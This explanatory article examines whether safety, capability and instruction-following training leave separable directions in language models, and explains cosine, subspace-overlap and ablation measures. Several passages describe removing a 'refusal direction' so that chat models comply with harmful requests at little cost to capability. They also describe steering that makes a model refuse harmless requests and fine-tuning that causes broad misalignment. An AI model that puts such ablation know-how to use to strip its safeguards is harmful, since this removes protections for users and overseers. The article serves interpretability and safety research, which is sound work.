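# Whether safety, capability and instruction-following training occupy separable directions in a language model

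## What models are trained for and what it means for a behaviour to have a direction

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build one in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to trillions of tokens of existing text. Post-training, which is all later training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers want three things from the assistant. Capability is how well it does ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. Instruction-following is doing what a prompt asks, in the form it asks for. Safety, in most of the research on this topic, means refusing or avoiding harmful outputs. Researchers disagree about whether training for these three aims makes separate or overlapping changes inside the network.

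### The stages of training

Post-training usually has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes the purpose of this stage as teaching models to follow instructions and to answer in the desired format and style. The second stage, preference optimisation, uses prompts that are each paired with two answers. The most common method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip a stage. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes fine-tuning followed directly by reinforcement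 learning.

In the best-documented open models, the training stages overlap in what they teach, rather than leaving capability to pretraining, instruction-following to fine-tuning and refusal to preference optimisation. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of a model family developed mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. Instruction data enters before post-training, in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" phase at the end of pretraining. After that, the data for capability, instruction-following and safety mostly arrives together. The shares below are calculated from the published counts for Olmo 3 Think 7B, the smaller of the family's two reasoning models.

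| Kind of data | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 42% | 20% | 29% |
| Code | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Chat and instruction-following | 20% | 33% | 49% |
| Safety | 4% | 6% | none listed |
| Other | 5% | 29% | none listed |
| Total | 2.27 million examples | 200,000 pairs | 104,869 prompts |

Scores on safety tests do not follow the safety data either. The larger Think model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 64.8 on safety after fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference optimisation and 68.8 after reinforcement learning, then 83.6 when the developers ran reinforcement learning for longer on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning stage has no safety category, so its gains did not come from a dedicated block of safety training, although its general-chat prompts may include a few harmful requests. The sister model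 that answers without written reasoning started at 92.1 and ended at 89.5.

Developers mix data for different goals partly to repair losses from earlier training. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, reports that a first round of preference training improved the model overall but weakened its mathematical reasoning and instruction-following. The developers then added data for both, along with several safety datasets, to make a single set of 478,000 pairs that served all the goals.

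A single reward can also combine two goals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness, *h*, and another scores it for compliance with the safety policy, *s*. Both scores are between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. An answer that seriously breaks the policy gets a reward of 0, however detailed and useful it is. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. How much a small gain in safety raises the reward depends on how helpful the answer already is, so no part of the training signal belongs to safety alone.

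Finding out whether safety, capability and instruction-following occupy separable directions therefore requires examining the trained network, since the training schedule doesn't show this.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, which each layer updates. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026), so each of its activations is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

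Each layer changes the list by addition. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, simplified a little, if *x* is a token's activation at the start of a layer, then

*x′* = *x* + Attn(*x* and the activations of earlier tokens)

*x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step processes each token's list separately. The result, *x″*, goes to the next layer. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

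A direction is a line through this space, given by a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation and this vector gives how far the activation lies along the direction, and this number is used as a measure of whatever the direction represents. A few directions together span a subspace, such as a plane.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to single words, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the claim, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version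 is hard to refute, but each new feature in each new model needs its own evidence that it is a direction.

The survey also describes a case in which success depended on defining the feature correctly. Researchers trained a small network on the moves of the board game Othello, then tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that amounts to finding a direction. The probe was right 62 to 75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, and 99% of the time when it classified them as the current player's or the opponent's. A failed search for a "safety direction" could likewise mean that safety, as the researcher defined it, is not the category the model uses.

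### Estimating a direction

The most common way to estimate a behaviour's direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. For refusal, the two sets are typically harmful and harmless requests, and the resulting vector is the refusal direction.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three harmless prompts give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with average (2, 2). Three harmful ones give (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), with average (5, 6). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the harmless average is at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 and the harmful average is at 7.8. A new prompt with activation (4, 5) is at 6.4, closer to the harmful average.

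The method picks up every difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Suppose the first number in this example tracks harmfulness, the second tracks prompt length, and the harmful prompts happened to be longer. The true direction for harm would then be (1, 0), and the estimate would miss it by 53 degrees. A long but harmless prompt at (2, 9) would score 8.4, above the average for harmful prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a direction recovered from a finite set of contrasting prompts may carry other factors that occur alongside the target. The design of the prompt sets therefore matters a good deal, especially for safety, since harmful requests tend to differ from harmless ones in topic and tone as well.

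Finding a direction in a finished model also doesn't show that post-training created it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models (models with pretraining only) with their post-trained versions on the simple task of judging whether a statement, with or without a negation, is true. Linear probes recovered the truth value almost perfectly from every model, but several base models gave answers that did not use it, and post-training corrected those answers. On this evidence, training can "leave a direction" either by creating a new one or by connecting an existing one to the output.

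### Directions in the weights

Activations change with each prompt, but the weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes, change only during training. Subtracting the weights before a stage of training from the weights after it gives that stage's weight update, which also has a direction.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) use two such updates. The first is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, which includes everything post-training changed. Because this combines all three aims, they made the second by fine-tuning base models only on the safe responses in a safety dataset. Each update consists of large tables of numbers, one for each weight matrix in the network. Singular value decomposition splits a table into simple components, each with a direction and a strength, and ranks them from strongest to weakest.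 If a table had two components, with strengths 3 and 1, the first would account for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the table's squared size. The few strongest directions span a subspace that summarises what the training mainly changed. Researchers can then check whether the updates from safety training and, say, mathematics training point into the same subspace.

### More features than dimensions

Perfectly separate directions are perpendicular, and a space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably has to represent many more features of text than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard account of how a network could do this. They trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active often, the network kept the two most important ones, at right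 angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 31% along its neighbour's direction. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference, and they call storing more features than dimensions superposition. Superposition works well when features are rare, because two of them are seldom active together and the network can filter out weak false readings. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model has space for very many. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how far toy results carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a later survey (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026),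 treats the overlap of directions and the ability to recover each feature as two conditions that need separate tests.

Because of superposition, some overlap between two behaviours' directions is expected even if the model handles them separately. Nearly perpendicular directions are also common by chance. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√2304, or 0.02, which puts them about 89 degrees apart. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier claims to have found meaningful perpendicular concepts. The angle between two directions therefore means little unless it is compared with the angle expected by chance.

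### Telling directions apart and changing them one at a time

The question has two parts. The first is whether capability, instruction-following and safety training leave distinguishable directions in the model. This is geometric separation, meaning that the behaviours' directions or subspaces overlap little, and researchers measure it with overlap scores. The second is whether each behaviour can be changed while the others stay as they were. This is functional separation, and researchers usually test it by ablation, removing a component and recording which behaviours change.

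Moving an activation a distance *a* along one direction changes its component along another by *a* times the cosine of the angle between them, which is half of *a* at 60 degrees and zero at 90. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that two features can change independently only if their directions are perpendicular. It gives an example from word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the profession. The geometry holds at the layer where the activation is moved, but later layers are not linear and can recombine what was separate. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other when someone intervenes on them. Conversely, a network that filters out weak interference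 could keep two behaviours separate even if their directions overlap somewhat.

The direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the one that controls it. In Gemma 2 2B, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that the two directions were almost identical for output format but about 83 degrees apart for hallucination, the production of false statements.

Experiments that change one behaviour and then check the others often find side effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) altered refusal, hallucination and bias in three open models by acting on directions, and measured the effects on nine groups of safety-related behaviour. All five methods had substantial side effects. Interventions on refusal shifted scores on commonsense moral judgment by up to 26%, and interventions against hallucination moved the models' political answers to the right in some models and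 to the left in others. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement, a word that other authors use for overlap between directions. In the more demanding, functional sense, two behaviours are entangled when changing one changes the other in proportion.

Functional separation would let researchers study refusal as a component with its own inputs and effects, instead of as a property of the whole network. It matters too for keeping models safe after release, when customers and researchers continue to fine-tune them. Ponkshe and colleagues note that fine-tuning on even harmless data can erode safety training. If safety had its own subspace, a developer could keep later updates out of it without losing anything else. Otherwise, any such protection would block some of the new learning. Separation would also help someone who wants to remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single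 direction in each of 13 open chat models, and took this as a sign of how brittle current safety training is.

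## How separation is measured

Scoring geometric separation takes little compute because the model stays unchanged, but the scores are easy to misread. Testing functional separation requires intervening in the model, and the results depend on which behaviours the researcher checks.

### The angle between two directions

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions *u* and *v*:

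cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

When two vectors have length one, their cosine similarity is their dot product. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.

The chance level of 1/√*d* is about 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions that several widely studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use. Two random directions in such a model are usually nearly perpendicular, so a report that its refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to its mathematics direction is weak evidence of anything. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84 degrees, which looks close to perpendicular, but it is more than six times the chance level and suggests that the two directions share something.

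Random vectors can give too low a baseline, because activations do not spread evenly over all the dimensions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one topic can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Directions from independently fine-tuned versions of one model had a cosine of 0.90, against a baseline of 0.11 measured in the model. The formula gives 0.014 for random vectors in that model's 5,120 dimensions, about an eighth of the measured baseline.

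Cosines near 1 also need a reference point, because noise makes estimates of the same direction differ. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly estimated the refusal direction in the small open model Llama 3.2 1B, using separate sets of 300 prompts, and the estimates agreed with a cosine of 0.99. In versions of the model fine-tuned to blur the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, agreement fell to around 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 between the directions for two behaviours would therefore show a real difference in the original model, but could be estimation noise in the fine-tuned ones.

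Even an exact cosine between two directions does not show whether the readings along them vary together. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that perpendicularity and statistical independence are different properties, using activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius one. The first and second coordinates are perpendicular directions, but an activation that reads 0.9 on the first can read at most 0.44 on the second, because the squares of all the coordinates add up to 1. Conversely, two directions at 60 degrees can give unrelated readings if correlations in the activations cancel the overlap.

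### Comparing subspaces

A behaviour may take up several directions, which together span a subspace, and comparing two subspaces takes several angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair that forms the first, and so on. If the columns of a matrix *G* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of *Q* do the same for the second, then the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of *G*ᵀ*Q*, the table of dot products between the two sets. *JIVEAdapter* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning one model for several tasks, includes a proof and credits the result to Björck and Golub (1973).

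The overlap score of two *k*-dimensional subspaces is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θ*ₖ*) / *k*

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. It is the average share of its squared length that a vector from one subspace keeps when projected onto the other.

Take three perpendicular unit vectors *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. The first plane contains *e*₁ and *e*₂. The second contains *e*₁ and a vector tilted 60 degrees from *e*₂ towards *e*₃, which is cos 60° *e*₂ + sin 60° *e*₃. The table of dot products is

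| | *e*₁ | cos 60° *e*₂ + sin 60° *e*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| *e*₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

Whether 0.625 is high depends on the space's number of dimensions, *d*. A random unit vector has on average 1/*d* of its squared length along any one direction, and so *k*/*d* of it inside a *k*-dimensional subspace. The expected overlap of two random *k*-dimensional subspaces is also *k*/*d*, as *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe content in image generators, points out. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, this is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, so a score of 0.625 would be 1,280 times chance. In three dimensions, chance is 2/3, because any two planes through the origin share a line. A score of 0.625 would then be slightly below chance.

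Reporting overlap as a multiple of chance makes it seem more dramatic than the raw score does. Nadaf ran the same text through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, presenting it once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and built a four-dimensional "persona" subspace from the difference in activations. Subspaces from four unrelated subject areas had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. Identical subspaces would have a score of 1, or 1,280 times chance. The overlap is strong, but the typical angle between the subspaces is still about 45 degrees.

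Very different arrangements can also have the same average overlap. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and so do two planes whose principal angles are both 45 degrees. In the first case, someone could change one behaviour without moving along the other plane by avoiding the shared direction. In the second, every direction in one plane has a component in the other. The list of principal angles distinguishes these cases, so it is more useful than the average alone.

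Papers also define the score differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, averages the cosines without squaring them, so the example above would score 0.75 instead of 0.625. It compares its scores with those of 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) averages the angles themselves. The example would then score 30 degrees, while random subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions would average about 88.7 degrees. When the subspaces differ in size, researchers usually divide by the smaller number of dimensions, so a score of 1 means only that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. A single refusal direction inside a 50-dimensional subspace for general question-answering would score 1, even though the other 49 dimensions are unrelated to refusal.

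### Removing the refuse-or-comply component

Two subspaces can overlap because of something the test prompts share. In studies of refusal, the most obvious shared element is the decision to refuse or comply. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, compared five categories of request that models refuse: harmful acts, copyright violations, sexual content, deception, and breaches of platform policy. They ran each request twice, once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one activation from the other. They also instructed the model in both runs to begin its answer with the word "refuse" or "comply". In every category, the difference therefore includes the switch between these two answers as well as anything specific to that category. If the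 switch is the largest part of the difference, all five categories will look alike.

The two planes from the worked example illustrate the inflation. Suppose both planes contain the refuse-or-comply direction, *e*₁, and the second direction in each is specific to its category. The raw overlap is 0.625. Removing *e*₁ leaves one direction per category, 60 degrees apart, and the overlap drops to 0.25.

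To find the component in a real model, Sharma and colleagues first measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing each request:

margin = log P(refuse) − log P(comply)

They pooled the activation differences from all categories and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary most. They removed the two components that correlated best with the margin from each difference, then built the category subspaces from the two strongest components of what was left. Before this removal, most pairs of categories had high overlap scores. Afterwards the scores ranged from low to high, so the comparison could distinguish related categories from unrelated ones.

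The size of the overlaps depends on how many components the correction removes, although the ranking of the pairs stayed much the same when Sharma and colleagues varied that number. Correlation with the margin is also only a proxy for taking part in the decision. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the average difference before computing the components, so their subspaces describe how the differences vary from request to request and leave out what is constant. The average they subtracted is itself a difference-of-means direction, like the refusal direction.

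Whether to remove the decision to refuse depends on the question. Researchers should remove it when testing whether a model handles copyright and violence separately. When they are testing whether safety as a whole is separate from mathematics, removing it may discard most of what safety training added.

Other shared features cause the same problem. Nadaf found that subspaces for writing style had an overlap of 0.801 across subject areas, higher than that of the persona subspaces. This comparison is misleading, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in computer code. Nadaf therefore checked whether the core shared by the persona subspaces lies inside the core shared by the style subspaces. The overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The two cores are still far from perpendicular, since the overlap expected by chance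 was about 0.0016.

### Comparing weight updates

Weight updates raise a further problem, which is how many directions to count, since singular value decomposition may split each table into thousands of components, most of them weak. For this purpose, Ponkshe and colleagues use Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO). The researcher chooses a share η of each table's squared size and keeps the fewest components that together reach it. For the earlier example of a table with strengths 3 and 1, η = 0.9 keeps one direction and η = 0.95 keeps both. If this leaves *k*₁ directions for the first update and *k*₂ for the second, then

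MSO = (sum of squared cosines of the principal angles) / min(*k*₁, *k*₂)

The expected MSO for random subspaces is max(*k*₁, *k*₂)/*d*. In 4,096 dimensions, an MSO of 0.5 is about 50 times chance if both updates keep 40 directions. If the larger keeps 2,000, chance is 0.49, so the same score is barely above it. At η = 1, two tables that use every dimension always score 1. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore plot both MSO and the chance level against η, and the important quantity is the distance between the two curves. They also apply MSO to activations, replacing the weight table with a table that has one row per prompt.

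Some evidence suggests that a variance threshold can recover real structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data produced by five independent hidden processes. Capturing 95% of the variance in a network's activations would take 10 dimensions if the network represented each process in its own subspace, and 135 if it represented all the combinations jointly. During training, the number fell to about 10. For a commercial language model, nobody knows the correct number of dimensions in advance, so the choice of threshold remains a judgment.

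MSO counts all the directions that pass the threshold equally, however much stronger the first is than the last. It also ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an MSO of 1 because they span the same subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues use this property to test whether safety has its own subspace. If it does, the updates from safety training and from fine-tuning on harmful examples should both fall in it and overlap strongly, even though they push behaviour in opposite directions. Each component of an update acts as a rule of the form "when the input contains *v*, add *u* to the output", and MSO, in the usual layout of the weight tables, compares only the *u* directions. Two kinds of training could therefore add the same directions to the output in response to quite different inputs, and MSO would not show the difference.

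The energy-kept ratio puts a related question to a single update: how much of it falls inside a given subspace? If Δ is the update and *P* projects onto the subspace, then

energy kept = ‖*P*Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the table. An update of (3, 4) keeps 16/25, or 64%, of its energy in the subspace of the second coordinate. A random update keeps a share equal to the subspace's share of the dimensions, so a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions keeps 25% by chance.

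The ratio fits the two conditions that Ponkshe and colleagues set for a safety subspace. Updates that affect safety should lie mostly inside the subspace, and updates for unrelated tasks should barely enter it, so that projecting the unrelated updates onto it leaves safety unchanged. If both conditions hold, a mathematics update and a harmful one should have very different ratios. However, similar ratios do not prove that the subspace is unimportant, because the size of a weight change does not reliably predict its effect. Ponkshe and colleagues found that parts of an update with equal energy could change behaviour by different amounts.

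### Separating two groups of prompts

The measures so far compare two directions or two subspaces. A separability index starts from one direction and two groups of prompts, and measures how cleanly the direction tells the groups apart. Brugere and colleagues use

index = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2)² / (variance of group 1 + variance of group 2)

where the means and variances are those of the activations' positions along the direction. In the two-number example from the previous section, the three harmless prompts fall at 2.2, 2.0 and 4.2 along the estimated refusal direction, and the three harmful ones at 7.2, 7.0 and 9.2. The means are 2.8 and 7.8 and each variance is about 0.99, so the index is 25/1.97, or about 12.7. Doubling every activation would leave it unchanged.

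*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses a related measure, *d*′, which divides the distance between the means by the typical spread within a group. The index equals *d*′²/2. If both groups follow a bell curve, an index of 0.5 (a *d*′ of 1) means that a random harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a random harmless one 76% of the time. This percentage, called the AUC, is 50% when there is no separation and 100% when separation is perfect.

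Separation scores depend heavily on the layer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless prompts that look risky enough for models to refuse. A linear probe reached an AUC of 86% at layer 13 but only 68% at layer 29, and the ratio of between-group to within-group variation fell from 0.357 to 0.207. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar ratio for three reasons a model may decline to answer. The ratio peaked in the middle layers at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for questions about invented things, but did not rise notably there for ambiguous questions.

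If the activation space has more dimensions than there are prompts, some direction will separate any two groups of prompts perfectly, even random ones. Researchers guard against this by testing the direction on new prompts or by shuffling the labels. In one version of their method, Brugere and colleagues recomputed the index for 50 random relabellings of each batch to find out how much separation came from noise.

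A high index can also reflect the wording of the prompts. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a probe distinguished refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones with high accuracy from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The paper's explanation is that the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have picked up vocabulary. Separation that appears only in later layers, on prompts matched for topic and phrasing, is better evidence that the model computes the distinction.

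A low index is just as ambiguous, because it applies to only one direction. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to lower the index, the AUC along the estimated refusal direction dropped from 100% to between 53% and 59%. The best linear classifier, which could use any direction, still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the distinction had moved to directions that the difference of averages did not capture.

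### Projecting out a direction

To learn whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene. The standard test removes an activation's component along a unit vector *r*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

The dot product of the activation (4, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 6.4. Subtracting 6.4 times the direction leaves (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along (0.6, 0.8). The rest of the network then runs on the altered activation. If the model refuses less often, refusal depended on something along the removed direction. Evidence of functional separation also requires showing that mathematics, factual recall, instruction-following and other safety behaviours did not change.

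*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal. It does not claim that the direction is the causal route, because other features may share it, especially in a model that uses superposition. Another reason is that the altered activation may be unlike any the model normally produces, so a change in behaviour could come from disruption.

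Adding a direction where it is normally absent strengthens a test based on removing it. Nadaf did both with the persona subspace. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Random controls had neither effect. By these tests the subspace was both necessary and sufficient for the broad misbehaviour, but it was not functionally separate, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from the weight changes computed at each training step, misalignment stayed at about 27%.

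Perpendicular directions can still influence each other through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues designed a stricter test for pairs of directions. Using 128 harmful prompts, they removed one direction and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. A perpendicular pair of refusal directions failed the test, but some other pairs came close to passing. The test doesn't cover the directions' effects on the rest of the model's behaviour.

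### Trade-off curves

An intervention usually changes several behaviours to some degree. Researchers can vary its strength and plot the harm reduced against the usefulness lost. Ponkshe and colleagues did this with a model fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. They deleted more and more of the resulting weight update, starting with the part along the strongest directions of safety training or of post-training as a whole. At each step they measured the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, and another model rated the harmfulness of its answers to dangerous requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

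Suppose fine-tuning added 20 percentage points of accuracy and 1 point of harmfulness, and deleting part of the update removes 0.8 points of that harmfulness. If the deletion also lowers accuracy by 2 points, it has removed most of the added harmfulness but only a tenth of the added accuracy, so the two are largely separate. If it lowers accuracy by 16 points, both gains have shrunk by 80%. The two are then entangled in the proportional sense, and deleting a random part of the update might have worked as well. Results across a range of deletion strengths are more informative than a result at any one strength, because any intervention looks harmless if it is very weak and destructive if it is very strong.

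Both scores behind the curve can mislead. Accuracy on mathematics is weak evidence of whether the model still follows formatting instructions or recalls facts. Harm scores can make a broken model look safe because, as Brugere and colleagues note, harm classifiers count gibberish, evasions and off-topic replies as safe answers. When they compared several ways of making refusals harder to remove, the method with the lowest worst-case harm on one model, Mistral 7B, left at least 38% of its answers incoherent or evasive. They therefore also scored coherence, directness, general knowledge and the refusal of harmless requests. Nadaf similarly counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

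Refusals are hard to detect reliably. On a sample of 500 harmful prompts, Brugere and colleagues detected refusals both by searching for stock phrases and by using a judge model. The two methods agreed on 88% of the answers from one version of Llama 3.2 1B and 65% from another. Most of the disagreements on the second version were over vague non-answers, which the judge model classified as refusals and the phrase search did not. A difference of a few percentage points between two results on a trade-off curve may therefore come from the scoring method.

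### Double dissociation and controls

If removing component A from a model eliminates 80% of its refusals and lowers its mathematics score by 2%, refusal may depend on A specifically, or it may be fragile, so that any damage of that size would hurt it more than mathematics. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and solved it with double dissociation. This requires a second component, B, whose removal has the opposite effect, such as a 60% loss in mathematics and a 3% drop in refusals. Fragility cannot explain both results, because refusal would have to be more fragile than mathematics in one case and less fragile in the other.

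When a study tests more than two behaviours, the results form a table. Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for each of five categories in turn and recorded how the refuse-or-comply margin changed for all five. If the categories were fully separate, the changes would be large on the diagonal, where the removed subspace matches the tested category, and small elsewhere. In their models, the changes off the diagonal were often comparable to those on it. This is weaker evidence against separation than it seems, because the subspaces they removed still contained the shared decision component, so each removal could have taken out part of the same mechanism for choosing whether to refuse or comply. Showing a double dissociation between safety and capability would also require a capability score in the table, and Sharma and colleagues measured only a leaning towards refusal.

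Experiments of this kind need a control that removes something random of the same size, usually a direction or a subspace with the same number of dimensions. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than the learned ones. As its control, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed random weights matched in number and size to the ones under study, which had almost no effect on harmfulness or usefulness.

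A random direction is a weak control because, in 4,096 dimensions, it holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Removing it changes almost nothing, so removing nearly any direction that the model uses will have a larger effect. A larger effect than the control's shows that a direction matters, but not that it is specific to safety. A fairer control would be a direction for something unrelated that holds the same share of the activation. Ponkshe and colleagues partly address this with two controls for their weight subspaces. One takes its directions from a random matrix, and the other picks them at random from the components of the real safety update. The second control tests whether the strongest directions of safety training differ from its weaker ones.

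### What each measure can show

The table summarises the measures, with the baseline each one needs and the main thing it leaves open.

| Measure | Baseline or control | Separation it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | about 1/√*d*, or a baseline measured in the model | Geometric, between two directions | Whether later layers recombine them |
| Overlap score | *k*/*d* | Geometric, between two subspaces | Which directions are shared, and whether the prompts caused the overlap |
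| Mode Subspace Overlap | max(*k*₁, *k*₂)/*d*, at several values of η | Geometric, between the main directions of two updates or sets of activations | Sign, relative strength, and which inputs trigger an update |
| Energy-kept ratio | The subspace's share of the dimensions | Geometric, between one update and a subspace | How much the kept part changes behaviour |
| Separability index | Shuffled labels and new prompts | Geometric, between two groups of prompts along one direction | Other directions, and differences in wording |
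| Projection | A random or unrelated direction of matched size | Functional, for the behaviours tested | Behaviours not tested, and general disruption |
| Trade-off curve | Removal of a random part of equal size | Functional, by degree | Losses that the two scores do not cover |
| Double dissociation | The same tests after removing a second component | Functional, in both directions | Behaviours outside the pair |

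## The case that safety behaviour has directions of its own

The evidence for separate safety directions comes mainly from experiments on refusal. Proponents argue that a chat model's refusals depend on a very small part of its activation space, and that changing that part leaves most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. They first claimed that refusal depended on a single direction, and have since revised that claim several times.

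### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal by fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation. For each model, they chose one refusal direction from many candidates, partly because removing it had little effect on other behaviour.

The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests tested. When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction, the models refused far fewer, and a separate classifier rated many of the answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

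The claim that the refusal direction is necessary for refusal held less well for Llama 2. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers to 79.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, also without its refusal direction, gave harmful answers to 75 to 79% either way. Llama 2 therefore seems to have some other means of refusing that the system prompt activates.

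Removing the direction reduced capability only slightly. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, ARC of school science questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
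| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
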